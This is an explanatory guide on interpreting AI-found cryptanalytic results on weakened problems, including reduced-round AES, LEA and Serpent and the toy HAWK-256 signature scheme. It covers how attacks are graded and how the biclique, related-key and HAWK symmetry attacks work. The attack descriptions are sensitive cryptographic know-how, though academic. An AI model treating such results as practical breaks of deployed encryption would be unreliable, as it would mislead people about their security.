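# How to judge AI research results obtained on weakened versions of a problem

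## What a weakened problem is and why results on it are misread

A weakened variant of a research problem is a version made easier by changing its size, rules or goal. The full problem is the version that matters in the world. For example, breaking a cipher with ten scrambling steps is a full problem, and breaking the same cipher with three steps removed is a weakened variant. Proving a conjecture for one family of cases is also a weakened variant, as is trying a safety training method on a small model. AI systems now produce many results on weakened variants, and readers outside the field often mistake them for results on the full problem.

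In July 2026, Anthropic announced two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that is not in use, and the other was on a version of the cipher AES with seven of its ten rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) makes clear that neither attack requires changes to production software. Yet Antipov (2026) claimed in a Russian headline, *Claude Mythos Preview отказался работать по скрипту и случайно взломал современную систему*, that the model had accidentally cracked a modern encryption system. Neither attack did so, because HAWK is not an encryption system and the attack on AES does not work on the full cipher. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, was more careful and included the words "reduced AES" in the article's description, but left them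 out of the headline, which is all that many people see.

### Keys, ciphers and rounds

A cipher uses a secret value, called the key, to turn readable text (the plaintext) into unreadable text (the ciphertext). Anyone who has the key can reverse the process. AES, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2001, is a block cipher, meaning that it encrypts data in blocks. Each AES block is 128 bits long, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. The key can be 128, 192 or 256 bits long. AES-128 uses the shortest of these, so it has 2^128 possible keys.

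AES gets its strength from repeating a set of operations called a round. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) defines a round as four operations on a four-by-four grid of bytes: replacing each byte according to a fixed table, shifting the rows, mixing the columns, and combining the grid with part of the key material. One round omits one of these operations. AES-128 has ten rounds, and the versions with longer keys have twelve and fourteen. After one or two rounds, the output still carries patterns from the input, which further rounds hide. A researcher can therefore reduce the number of rounds to get a version that is easier to break but still recognisably the same cipher.

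The rules must also specify what the attacker may do. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker tries to work out a fixed, unknown key by submitting any text and seeing it encrypted under that key, as many times as the attack requires. This is a generous allowance, and theoretical attacks often assume an impractical number of encryptions. The 2026 attack on seven-round AES, for example, assumes 2^105 chosen plaintexts.

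### Counting cost in powers of two

An attacker who can try every key can break any cipher. This is the generic attack, the baseline that a cleverer method has to beat, and for AES-128 it takes up to 2^128 trials. Cryptographers write the work an attack takes as a power of two, so adding one to the exponent doubles the work and adding ten multiplies it by about a thousand. An attack that takes 2^80 trials is about a trillion times as much work as one that takes 2^40, but newcomers tend to read the exponents as ordinary quantities and think it is only twice as much.

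The Bitcoin network gives a sense of scale because its machines only repeat one simple calculation, a hash. Its average rate came close to 1.1 × 10^21 hashes a second in late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). If one hash counts as one operation, the whole network would take about a nanosecond to do 2^40 operations, eighteen minutes to do 2^80, and ten billion years to do 2^128.

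A single attacker has much less computing power, but an attack requiring 2^40 work is still practical. Anthropic puts the work needed for its attack on HAWK-256, a small challenge version of HAWK, at 2^38, and SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) gives the running time as three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. At that rate, 2^40 would take about 15 hours. By contrast, *Universal security*, by Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé, estimates the energy needed to break AES-128 by extrapolating from a large computation on ordinary processors. The estimate is enough energy to bring all the water on Earth to the boil sixteen thousand times.

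The word "attack" causes much of the confusion, because cryptographers use it for any method that violates a security assumption, however much data or computation it needs. Aumasson's *Too Much Crypto* describes an imaginary attack on AES in which the attacker makes 2^100 chosen-plaintext queries, performs 2^80 operations, and then makes a single guess as to whether the box being queried contains AES or something random. The guess is right 50.1% of the time. Nobody could use this attack to read a message, but Aumasson writes that academic cryptographers would agree it means AES is broken.

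### Why researchers weaken a problem on purpose

Work on the full problem often produces nothing to measure. The best key-recovery attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 that Aumasson lists takes about 2^126 operations, and he judges that in practice it would take more work than trying every key. A team that works for a year on the full cipher and finds nothing better cannot tell whether its technique came close or was hopeless from the start.

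Removing rounds from a cipher makes progress in attacking it measurable. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of 191 code-breaking tasks for AI models, lists the best known attacks on shortened AES as taking roughly 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. The five-round attack is trivial to run, the six-round attack is feasible on one server, and the seven-round attack is infeasible for anyone. These figures measure how far present techniques go, so a new idea that lowers one of them is useful even if it does not weaken the full cipher. Anthropic gives two further reasons for studying shortened ciphers: techniques found on them might one day extend to the full cipher, and the simpler problems help people estimate how secure the full cipher is.

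Aumasson regards these attacks as negative results presented as positive ones. Because the number of rounds is adjustable, researchers can report that they broke one more round than last time instead of reporting that they failed again to break the full cipher. This is mostly good news for the designers, since it means that capable people spent time on the cipher and got only part of the way. Designers should worry when nobody has published any attack on their cipher, because probably nobody has looked hard at it. Too little analysis was one reason some candidates dropped out of past design competitions.

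This seems right for small advances against a cipher that many people have studied for decades. It is less reassuring when the work needed to attack a variant suddenly falls by a large amount, because the earlier slow progress may have reflected a lack of effort more than a strong design.

### Which way the inference runs

If removing rounds from a cipher can only help the attacker, a proof that the shortened cipher resists attack also applies to the full cipher, but a successful attack on the shortened cipher may not. Let W(r) be the number of operations that the fastest attack needs on r rounds of a ten-round cipher, so that W(7) is no greater than W(10). An attack that breaks seven rounds in 2^40 operations shows that W(7) is at most 2^40, but W(10) could still be 2^41 or 2^128. A proof that every attack on seven rounds needs at least 2^100 operations would show that W(10) is at least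 2^100 as well.

If every round of a cipher uses its own independent key, an attack on the full cipher also works on a version with fewer rounds. Suppose an attacker has a method that breaks ten rounds but faces only seven. The attacker can make up three more round keys, use them to apply the three missing rounds to every ciphertext, and run the ten-round method on the result. Breaking seven rounds therefore takes at most slightly more work than breaking ten. In real ciphers such as AES, the round keys all come from one short key and the made-up rounds would not match it, so the argument supports a strong expectation but is not a proof.

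Failures also need careful interpretation. Proofs that no attack exists are very rare for ciphers, so a failure is usually just an attempt that did not work, and it carries over to the full problem only for the same method and resources. Fluri and colleagues describe a run in which the model Claude Mythos 5 gave a four-round version of the cipher ChaCha to a general-purpose logic solver, which did not finish in time. We can safely conclude that the same solver would not have broken all twenty rounds in the same time, but not that four rounds are secure, because Aumasson reports a practical attack on five rounds with a complexity of about 2^16.

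The logic is reversed for a defence, because researchers weaken the attacker. Suppose a filter is meant to stop a language model from giving dangerous instructions. Blocking a hundred clumsy requests proves little, because the filter may still let through the first skilful one. But if it lets through a clumsy request, it has failed against skilled attackers too, since they can send the same request.

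Cryptographers respond to this by testing ciphers against attackers with unrealistic powers. The established test lets the attacker request decryptions as well as encryptions. Aumasson concedes that this rarely matches real life, but a cipher that is safe under those conditions is at least as safe under milder ones. By the same reasoning, he gives little weight to designers' reports that they could not break their own cipher. Until others have tried, the cipher has been tested only by its designer, who may not be a strong attacker.

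### When the logic fails

All of this depends on the change making the problem easier in every respect. Fluri and colleagues write that cutting rounds "monotonically weakens" a scheme, which is a fair working assumption for most ciphers, but it has exceptions. In *More Rounds, Less Security?*, Guo, Jean and colleagues (2015) studied constructions for which an attack takes less work as the number of rounds goes up. The effects they found are small, never beating exhaustive search by more than a factor equal to the number of rounds, and they do not call them attacks. But they also collect clearer exceptions from earlier work on hash functions, which condense a message into a short fingerprint. Biham and Chen found 82 rounds of the hash function SHA-0 easier to attack than 80, so failing to break 80 rounds would not have shown that 82 were safe. Sasaki found that Whirlpool, another hash function,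 resists one type of attack less well at six and a half rounds than at six.

A safety margin counted in rounds does not protect against every attack. Slide attacks work on certain ciphers whose rounds are all identical, and they take the same amount of work however many rounds there are, so success on a short version does carry over to the full one. Earlier public work on SpoC, an encryption scheme from a NIST competition, had got through only some of its 18 scrambling steps or had attacked a smaller version. Two AI models then found an attack that does not depend on the number of steps. SpoC skips an initial scrambling stage when the message and its accompanying data are both empty, and the attack uses this to recover the full key from two queries.

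Weakening a scheme can also introduce flaws that the original does not have. Fluri and colleagues used a language model to help shrink many of their schemes, and some of the shrunken versions had such flaws. The shortened code for one hash function, Twister, stopped reading the message before its end, so the last words had no effect on the fingerprint. Each of the five AI models they tested had eight or nine wins that relied on flaws of this type. These wins are not evidence about the full scheme, or even about how far a technique reaches, because the shrinking created the flaw.

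### Two questions about one result

Whether a result on a weakened problem makes a cipher in use less safe, or brings a conjecture closer to proof, is a separate question from what it shows about the AI that found it, and the answers can be very different. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. Anthropic sees no immediate practical consequence, because the attack does not work on the full cipher. But the best earlier attack on those 13 rounds needed about 2^86 operations, and the model's attack recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer.

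Fluri and colleagues built much of their benchmark on this difference. They grant that their scaled-down schemes may be of limited interest to cryptographers, but use them because a hard problem can measure a model's ability whether or not anybody needs the answer. Some people confuse the model's ability with the threat to real encryption, and conclude from a strong result that their bank's encryption is in danger. Others make the same mistake when they conclude that the model did little because that encryption is still safe.

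Three kinds of reader have to act on such results. A lab whose model has found something has to decide whom to warn, when to publish and how to describe the result. Anthropic, for example, sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June, weeks before it announced anything. A reviewer has to decide whether the result is correct and whether it improves on others' best result on the same variant. A forecaster has to decide how far to move an estimate of when AI systems will solve full problems of this kind, and has to treat the result's significance for the problem and its significance for AI capability as separate pieces of evidence.

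## The scale cryptographers use to grade an attack

Labs, reviewers and forecasters need to know how serious an attack is before they can act on it. Cryptographers have several conventions for judging this. The most basic sets a very low bar for what counts as an attack, and the others sort the attacks that meet it by the resources they require and what the attacker gains.

### What counts as an attack

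In academic cryptography, breaking a cipher means finding any weakness that takes less work to exploit than trying every key. Schneier's *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* gives the example of a cipher with 2^128 possible keys. A method that takes 2^110 encryptions counts as a break, even if it needs unrealistic amounts of known or chosen text (2^56 blocks) or storage (2^80 units).

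Designers also make explicit security claims, for example that a hash function offers 256 bits of security against someone looking for an input that produces a given output. Any method that beats the claim is an attack too, even if it takes 2^234 operations.

One argument for such a strict standard is that designers cannot know where people will use a cipher. In *Related-Key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256*, Biryukov and Khovratovich (2009) write that designers try to build "ideal" components, which engineers can put into the widest possible range of systems without further analysis. Any departure from the ideal is then a defect, however much computation it takes to exploit. The standard is also easy to apply, because two cryptographers can agree that 2^234 is less than 2^256 without agreeing on how much computation an attacker can do.

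Aumasson objects that this comparison is about numbers and has little to do with security. Doing 2^200 operations is as impossible as doing 2^256, so users would notice no difference if a cipher dropped from the higher level to the lower. He calls judging security by exponents alone "cryptographic numerology", a term he borrows. His objection seems right about danger, but the strict standard is still useful for finding out whether a design has a flaw at all.

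Schneier (2000) had made the same distinction when NIST chose the cipher Rijndael to become AES over other finalists, including Twofish, which his own team had designed. He separated academic breaks, such as an imaginary attack on Rijndael in 2^100 steps, from breaks that let someone read encrypted traffic. He expected an academic attack within five years but did not believe that anyone would ever find an attack that let someone read Rijndael traffic, so he had "serious academic reservations" about the cipher and no engineering reservations. The two best-known attacks on the full cipher came in 2009 and 2011, later than he predicted, and neither lets anyone read traffic.

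### Certificational attacks

An attack is called certificational if it meets the academic definition but requires far too many resources to carry out. The term goes back at least to 1981 and a proposal for strengthening DES, the US encryption standard before AES. A DES key has only 56 bits, so trying every key takes 2^56 trials. Under the proposal, users would encrypt with one key, decrypt with a second, and encrypt again with the first. The two keys together have 112 bits, so trying every pair would take 2^112 trials.

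Merkle's thesis (1979) described a weakness in a scheme for multiple encryption that uses two keys in three steps. Merkle and Hellman (1981), in *On the security of multiple encryption*, showed that an attacker could recover both keys by searching for them separately. For each of the 2^56 possible first keys, the attacker finds the plaintext that the first step would turn into a block of zeros, gets the keyholder to encrypt it, and uses the guessed key to undo the last step. If the guess is right, the result is the output of the middle step. The attacker then decrypts the block of zeros under each of the 2^56 possible second keys and looks for matches between the two lists. A match gives a candidate for both keys, which the attacker can test on a few other messages. The two searches take about 2^57 operations in total, whereas trying every pair of keys would take 2^112.

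However, the keyholder has to encrypt 2^56 plaintexts of the attacker's choosing, and the attacker has to store about as many results. According to Kaliski and Robshaw's *Multiple Encryption*, Merkle and Hellman themselves pointed out that this was impractical and called the flaw a "certificational weakness". Schneier later explained the phrase as evidence that a cipher does not perform as advertised.

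An attack is certificational if it beats the generic attack or the designers' claim but nobody has the resources to carry it out. A correct attack will always meet the first condition, but it can stop meeting the second as computers improve.

A certificational weakness can still change what experts recommend. Banks widely used two-key triple encryption, and Kaliski and Robshaw saw no practical problem with it. They still advised using three independent keys, partly because van Oorschot and Wiener (1991), in *A Known-Plaintext Attack on Two-Key Triple Encryption*, had since improved the attack so that it no longer needed chosen plaintexts. The improved attack needs only n ordinary messages with their encryptions, and about 2^120/n operations. Adding a third key took users little extra effort, so even a remote threat justified it.

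### Aumasson's four grades

The word "certificational" covers attacks ranging from those that save a factor of two to those that are almost practical. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson proposes four grades that separate these cases, partly to reduce misunderstandings with the public.

| Grade | Criterion | Aumasson's example | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysed | The attack exploits the cipher's internal structure, but is less efficient than a generic attack, both on paper and in practice | Recovering a 128-bit key in time 2^100 with memory 2^80 | None |
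| Attacked | The attack beats every generic attack on paper, but is practically impossible | Recovering a 256-bit key in time 2^220 | None |
| Wounded | The attack beats every generic attack, and further improvements could make it practical now or soon | Recovering a key in time 2^100 | Perhaps change the cipher, depending on the use |
| Broken | Someone could realistically carry out the attack now or soon | Recovering a key in time 2^80 | Change the cipher |

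The attack in the first example takes 2^100 steps rather than 2^128, but it needs so much memory that it is a worse use of money than trying every key. Someone who could afford 2^80 units of memory could buy key-testing circuits instead, and 2^80 circuits would get through all 2^128 keys in 2^48 steps each. Aumasson grants that a circuit costs more than a unit of memory, but that difference is small next to the gap between 2^48 and 2^100 steps.

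Aumasson also describes a case that fits the "wounded" grade. Researchers lowered their security estimate for BN256, an elliptic curve used in cryptography, from 128 bits to around 100. The internet company Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency Zcash moved to a stronger curve, although both acknowledged there was no practical risk.

A grade applies only to the exact target of the attack. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on 13-round LEA runs on a desktop computer, so that version is broken on Aumasson's scale. A practical break would require a feasible attack on all 24 rounds, so this result doesn't qualify, and the full cipher gets no grade from it.

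### What the attacker gets

Aumasson's grades mostly measure cost. An older ordering, due to the cryptographer Lars Knudsen, ranks attacks by what they give the attacker. CERT CVE's *Cryptanalysis*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, uses the same terms:

- **Total break:** the attacker finds the secret key.
- **Global deduction:** the attacker finds another way to encrypt and decrypt everything, without learning the key.
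- **Instance deduction:** the attacker deciphers a particular message without the key.
- **Information deduction:** the attacker learns something new about the plaintexts or ciphertexts.
- **Distinguishing algorithm:** the attacker can tell the cipher's output from random data.

An attacker who has the key can do everything else on the list, but a distinguisher may not make any of the other attacks possible. *On the Related-Key Attacks Against AES* (Daemen and Rijmen, 2012) describes the standard way to measure a distinguisher. The attacker sends queries to a box that contains either the cipher or a randomly chosen scrambling of the same size, then guesses which one is inside. The attacker's advantage is the probability of guessing correctly, minus one half. A distinguisher that guesses right 50.1% of the time has an advantage of 0.001.

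This ordering ignores how much computation an attack takes. A key recovery that takes 2^126 operations ranks at the top but is no practical threat, while a distinguisher, at the bottom, may run in seconds. Distinguishers can still affect a design. The designers of Keccak, the hash function that became the SHA-3 standard, increased its rounds from 18 to 24 after a distinguisher reached all 18. Aumasson thinks this was probably justified at the time, because nobody yet knew what the distinguisher might lead to. By the end of the SHA-3 competition, it was clear that 24 rounds left a very large security margin.

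Researchers have found other distinguishers that work on 12 rounds of AES, two more than AES-128 has, and Aumasson writes that nobody seems concerned. Distinguishers can work on far more rounds than anyone can break in a meaningful way.

### The comparison table

Papers that attack a cipher usually include a table comparing the new attack with earlier ones. Each row gives the number of rounds, the data, the time and the memory. Data is the number of blocks the keyholder must encrypt or decrypt for the attacker, and time is the attacker's own computation. The table or the surrounding text also specifies the attacker model, which is what the attacker may see and control. These rows come from such tables in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, by Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, and in a paper by Biryukov and Khovratovich.

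| Target | Rounds | Keys the attacker can query | Data | Time | Memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 8 of 10 | one | 2^126.3 | 2^125.0 | 2^102 | Bogdanov and colleagues |
| AES-128 | 8 of 10 | one | 2^88 | 2^125.3 | 2^8 | Bogdanov and colleagues |
| AES-128 | 10 of 10 | one | 2^88 | 2^126.2 | 2^8 | Bogdanov and colleagues |
| AES-192 | 12 of 12 | four, related | 2^123 | 2^176 | 2^152 | Biryukov and Khovratovich |
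| AES-256 | 14 of 14 | one | 2^40 | 2^254.4 | 2^8 | Bogdanov and colleagues |
| AES-256 | 14 of 14 | four, related | 2^99.5 | 2^99.5 | 2^77 | Biryukov and Khovratovich |

The two attacks on eight rounds show why time alone is not enough to grade an attack. The faster one needs about a fifth less computation but 2^94 times as much memory, and the keyholder has to process nearly a third of all possible blocks. Neither attack is better on every measure, so a careful paper lists both.

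The two attacks on AES-256 differ far more. Both cover all 14 rounds, but one takes 2^155 times as long as the other. Nearly all of the difference comes from letting the attacker query four related keys instead of one key. Reporting only that AES-256 "falls in 2^99.5" omits the most important column, which shows what keys the attacker can query.

A single column can make an attack pointless. MISTY1 is an internationally standardised cipher with 64-bit blocks. Aumasson cites an attack on the full version that takes 2^70 operations, which would take about one second at the Bitcoin network's rate. But the attack needs the encryptions of all 2^64 possible blocks. Anyone who had those could already decrypt any block under that key by looking it up, without finding the key. The researchers who found the attack called it clearly impractical.

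### The biclique attack on AES-128

The 2011 attack by Bogdanov and colleagues was the first to recover the key of the full AES-128 with less computation than trying every key. It extends the meet-in-the-middle method, in which the attacker computes forwards from the plaintext and backwards from the ciphertext, and checks whether the two results agree in between. The basic method works only if some parts of the key affect just one of the two computations. AES mixes the key in too quickly for that to hold over more than a few rounds.

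To get around this, the attacker divides the keys into groups and builds a biclique for each group. This is a structure that connects a set of ciphertexts to a set of the cipher's internal states, so that each key in the group links one state to one ciphertext. With 2^d states and 2^d ciphertexts, it covers 2^(2d) keys. The biclique handles three of the ten rounds for the whole group with little computation. For the other seven, the attacker stores a small number of complete computations and, for each key, recalculates only the parts that differ from the stored ones.

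The attack therefore still tries every key, but each trial takes less computation. For AES-128, this cuts the work by a factor of about 3.5. At the Bitcoin network's rate, the search would take just under three billion years instead of ten billion. The attacker would also need the keyholder to decrypt 2^88 blocks of the attacker's choosing, which would take about sixteen billion years on a device that handled ten gigabytes a second.

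In Knudsen's terms, this attack is a total break because it recovers the key. It is also certificational and belongs in Aumasson's "attacked" grade. Bogdanov and colleagues opened their conference talk by joking that AES-128 might need to be renamed AES-126, but they wrote in the paper that their attacks do not threaten the practical use of AES "in any way".

The Register (2011) called AES "broken" in its headline and received so many complaints that it added an update explaining that cryptographers use the word for any attack faster than brute force. The article also reported that there was no better cipher to switch to, which helps explain why users stayed with AES. Users of BN256 could move to a stronger curve, and users of two-key triple encryption could add a key, but leaving AES would have meant giving up the most closely studied cipher available to avoid a threat that did not exist.

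### The related-key attack on AES-256

The 2009 attack by Biryukov and Khovratovich has a much more alarming time, 2^99.5 against a 256-bit key, because it assumes a more powerful attacker. This attacker can also have blocks encrypted and decrypted under three other keys that differ from the secret key in ways the attacker has chosen.

These differences between keys are useful because they carry over into the round keys, where they can cancel differences between two blocks as they pass through the cipher. The attacker encrypts a large set of plaintexts under two of the keys, changes every ciphertext by a fixed amount, and decrypts the results under the other two. Occasionally, four texts fit the expected pattern all the way through and reveal parts of the key.

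A pair of plaintexts that passes the first round correctly produces such a quartet with probability 2^-96. Each batch of 2^72 plaintexts supplies about 2^72 of these pairs, so the attacker expects one quartet in every 2^24 batches. The attack uses 2^25.5 batches to get about three quartets. It processes each batch under four keys, so it processes 4 × 2^72 × 2^25.5 = 2^99.5 texts in total.

An ordinary system chooses its keys at random and independently, so the attacker never gets keys with the required relation. Biryukov and Khovratovich accept that related-key attacks may be harder to carry out in practice. They defend the model because resistance to such attacks was one of Rijndael's stated design goals, so their attack would also challenge a claim made for the cipher. Two years later, Bogdanov and colleagues, including Khovratovich, wrote that the related-key requirement is rarely practical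 and that such attacks do not threaten the use of AES.

Daemen and Rijmen, who designed AES, go further and argue that even the academic interest is very limited. They consider an attack model fair only if a perfect cipher would survive in it. They wrote down a natural rule governing which related keys an attacker may query, and showed that it would let an attacker recover 160 bits of key material from any cipher with only 500 queries. Success under this rule is therefore not evidence of a weakness particular to AES. They could repair the rule by forbidding the queries that make this possible while still allowing the ones Biryukov and Khovratovich need, but they call the result contrived.

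This makes the attack hard to grade. Judged on time alone, it would be "wounded", since Aumasson's example for that grade is 2^100. Its data and memory requirements fit "attacked" better. The attacker needs about 2.4 trillion terabytes of storage, and the keyholders must process 2^99.5 blocks, over two thousand times as many as in the biclique attack. "Attacked, in the related-key model" seems the fairest description. The attack does not apply to a system with a single random key.

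Engineers could respond without a new cipher by making sure their systems never use related keys, which Daemen and Rijmen recommend anyway. Aumasson would add that the cipher is rarely the weakest part of a system. He reckons that companies boasting of 256-bit keys often have systems an intruder could get into with about 2^5 units of effort.

### Objections to the scale

The unit of work is imprecise. Aumasson, who uses these figures himself, points out that cryptographers often count passes through an attack's inner loop as if each took the same amount of work. They tend to ignore the work of sorting and searching lists, and that fetching a value from a random place in memory is far slower than simple arithmetic.

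van Oorschot and Wiener's attack shows how much this can matter, because they worked out its price. They gave the attacker a billion dollars, 1990 technology and 2^32 known messages. Counted in operations, their attack needed about twelve million times less work than brute force. Counted in years, it was only about 6,500 times faster, taking 400 million years instead of 2.5 trillion. The money would buy 50 million key-testing chips for a brute-force search, but the new attack needed so much memory that the same sum paid for only 12,800 parallel searches.

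The usual reply is that the figures are only meant as orders of magnitude, which is enough when the margin is large. An error of a factor of a thousand changes the exponent by ten, and the exponents in Aumasson's examples of "wounded" and "broken" differ by twenty. This imprecision matters most when an attack barely beats brute force, as the biclique attack does. It can then be hard to choose between "analysed" and "attacked", but neither grade calls for any action. Anyone who needs to know which method is faster can design hardware for both, as Bogdanov, Kavun and colleagues did in *Better than Brute-Force* (2012) for the biclique attack and an optimised search of all AES-128 keys.

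A more serious problem is that the line between practical and impractical attacks moves. Merkle and Hellman's attack needs 2^56 chosen blocks, or about 576,000 terabytes. That was an absurd amount of data in 1981, but large cloud companies now store more, and a device encrypting ten gigabytes a second would produce it in under two years. Attacks also improve. The abstract Schneier quoted in *New Attack on AES* in 2009 put the related-key attack on AES-256 at 2^119, and by publication the figure had fallen to 2^99.5.

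Even experts can misjudge how close an attack is to being practical. Aumasson imagines an attack on AES-128 that takes 2^100 operations, and an attacker with ten billion processors, each testing ten billion keys a second, who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of success. An early version of his paper says this would take more than twelve thousand years. The correct figure is about twelve thousand seconds, or about three and a half hours. He fixed a calculation error in 2021, according to his revision notes. No one has such a machine, but the example makes a 2^100 attack look much closer to practical than he intended.

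Cryptographers allow for this in their grades. The "wounded" grade gives users time to switch before an attack becomes practical, and "broken" includes attacks that will be feasible in the near future. Careful authors also say when their verdicts apply, as van Oorschot and Wiener did when they wrote that two-key triple DES was "currently" not vulnerable in practice. The comparison table keeps the underlying figures, so anyone can regrade an old attack. Cryptographers still disagree about how much margin to leave. Daniel Bernstein predicted that his colleagues would come to see 128-bit keys as "uncomfortably risky". Aumasson quotes this prediction but disagrees with it, because he sees little practical difference between 128 and 256 bits.

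Different scales can give the same attack different grades. The attack on MISTY1 is a total break when graded by what it yields, "broken" when graded by running time, and useless in practice when graded by the amount of data it needs. Aumasson admits that his own scale fails in some cases. Some applications need only 80 bits of security, and a scheme built for them would count as broken from the start on his scale, even though it is secure enough for its purpose.

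He names three things that matter about an attack (the attacker model, the goal and the real cost) and does not try to combine everything into one score. If a report gives all three, most disagreements about the grade are about one of them. In the dispute over AES-256, for example, Daemen and Rijmen repeat Biryukov and Khovratovich's figures for data, time and memory without objection, and disagree only about whether an attacker should be allowed those four keys.

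## Identifying what was weakened and by how much

The first step in judging a result is to write down exactly which problem it solves. For a cryptographic attack, this description needs six entries. The table lists them for Claude Mythos Preview's attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices, using figures from Anthropic.

| Entry | LEA attack |
|---|---|
| Full problem | LEA with a 128-bit key and all 24 rounds |
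| Weakened variant | The same cipher with 13 rounds |
| Attacker's powers | Sees many texts encrypted under one unknown key |
| Goal | Recover the key |
| Best earlier result on this variant | 2^98 plaintext pairs and 2^86 work |
| Generic cost | 2^128 trials |

The new result goes underneath: fewer than 2^30 texts, and less than an hour on a desktop computer.

The earlier result has to be for the same variant, powers and goal, because otherwise a reader can mistake a change in the rules for a better method.

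Some kinds of weakening change how many steps a generic attack takes. Removing rounds doesn't shorten the key, so trying every key of 13-round LEA still takes up to 2^128 trials. But shortening a cipher's key to 40 bits reduces that search to 2^40 trials, so an attack on that version in 2^38 steps is only four times faster than trying every key.

The AI results of 2026 include attacks on versions with fewer rounds, smaller parameters or older key lengths. Some attacks assume a stronger attacker or have a weaker goal, and one gives an advantage only at very large sizes. Many results combine several of these.

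### Fewer rounds

The LEA attack does not affect the full cipher, but its effect on the 13-round version is dramatic, and the data requirement is a better measure of this than the amount of work. A device encrypting ten gigabytes a second would take more than ten trillion years to process 2^98 pairs of plaintexts, but less than two seconds to process 2^30 texts. The earlier work figure of 2^86 is misleading by itself, because reading 2^98 pairs takes more than 2^86 steps. By contrast, in the seven-round AES attack from the same announcement, Claude cut the running time several hundredfold but did not change the impossible data requirement.

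Anthropic describes the LEA work as unfinished. It gives the running time as under an hour in one place and a few hours in another. It has not yet established exactly how many texts the attack requires, why some keys are harder to recover, or how the method extends to 14 rounds. A reviewer should treat these details as provisional.

The model also found a practical way to recover the key from six rounds of Serpent-128. Serpent, a finalist in the competition that produced AES, has 32 rounds. Published work on six rounds needed more than 2^70 plaintext pairs and 2^90 decryptions. The share of rounds attacked, six of 32 for Serpent and 13 of 24 for LEA, is a poor way to compare ciphers because one round of Serpent and one round of LEA mix the data by different amounts. Comparing each attack with earlier ones on the same cipher is more useful.

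Anthropic also mentions gains of less than tenfold against the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. Its post does not identify the versions attacked, so readers cannot judge these results.

### Smaller parameters

Researchers weaken many public-key schemes by shrinking their parameters, because these schemes have no rounds to remove. The result is a toy instance, which has the same design but uses numbers small enough for an attack to finish. HAWK's sizes are named after n, the number of coefficients in each polynomial in a key. Its designers proposed HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 for use. They provided HAWK-256 only as a target for attackers, according to The Hacker News (2026).

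HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. A basis is a set of arrows that reaches every point of the grid if you take whole steps along them, and each lattice has infinitely many bases. HAWK's private key is a basis of the simplest possible grid. Its public key gives the lengths of those arrows and the angles between them, but not their directions. Anyone who can find a basis of that grid with the same lengths and angles can forge signatures.

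The usual way to attack such a scheme is to search for very short vectors, working on one block of dimensions at a time. The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the block. One common estimate is 2^(0.292β) for a block of β dimensions, so the computation doubles with every three or four dimensions added.

A symmetry of a lattice is a movement that puts the grid back onto itself, such as flipping graph paper over a diagonal. The points on the diagonal stay where they are, and they form a lattice with half as many dimensions. van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of HAWK's lattice could replace the problem with one at most half the size, which would halve the security level. HAWK's lattice is a simple grid with many symmetries, but the attacker sees it only through the public key and has to describe the symmetry in those terms.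 Nobody knew how to do that when they published the proof, so it did not affect HAWK at the time.

Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry, which replaces the variable x with −x in the polynomials that make up HAWK's lattice. This flips the sign of every odd-numbered coefficient, and doing it twice restores the original polynomial. Straznickas and Weis write in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that every earlier attack of this type that they know of used a different symmetry, complex conjugation, which saves the attacker less.

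The new flip for a given public key depends on the private key, so the attacker cannot write it down directly. But the flip must satisfy two sets of linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a lattice with n dimensions instead of the original 2n, and the flip is one of its shortest arrows. A method by the cryptographer Léo Ducas finds those arrows by solving problems in only n/2 + 1 dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles's construction then turns the flip into a working key.

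Straznickas and Weis give the costs in gates, which are elementary logic steps.

| Size | Block size, designers' estimate | Block size, new attack | Total cost, designers' estimate | Total cost, proven bound | Total cost, heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^147 |

Anthropic's announcement describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The proven reduction is smaller, partly because the proof allows for about four million separate searches on HAWK-512, whereas the designers' figure assumes 512. The heuristic estimate follows the designers' methods more closely and gives a reduction of about half. The proven and heuristic results are both valid answers to how much HAWK-512 was weakened, but they differ by a factor of 2^27.

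For HAWK-256, Anthropic's announcement says the attack's complexity fell from 2^64 to 2^38. The technical paper says that, for a single search, it fell from 2^62 to 2^38 under the simple formula above, or from 2^74 to 2^52 in gates. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out the mismatch and recommends citing the paper. Comparing 2^38 for the toy HAWK-256 with 2^108 for HAWK-512 would exaggerate the gap, because the two numbers measure different things.

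A single search takes 2^52 gates for HAWK-256 and 2^86 for HAWK-512. The attack recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. Because a HAWK-512 search takes 2^34 times as many gates, the same server would need millions of years for just one, and Straznickas and Weis did not attempt it.

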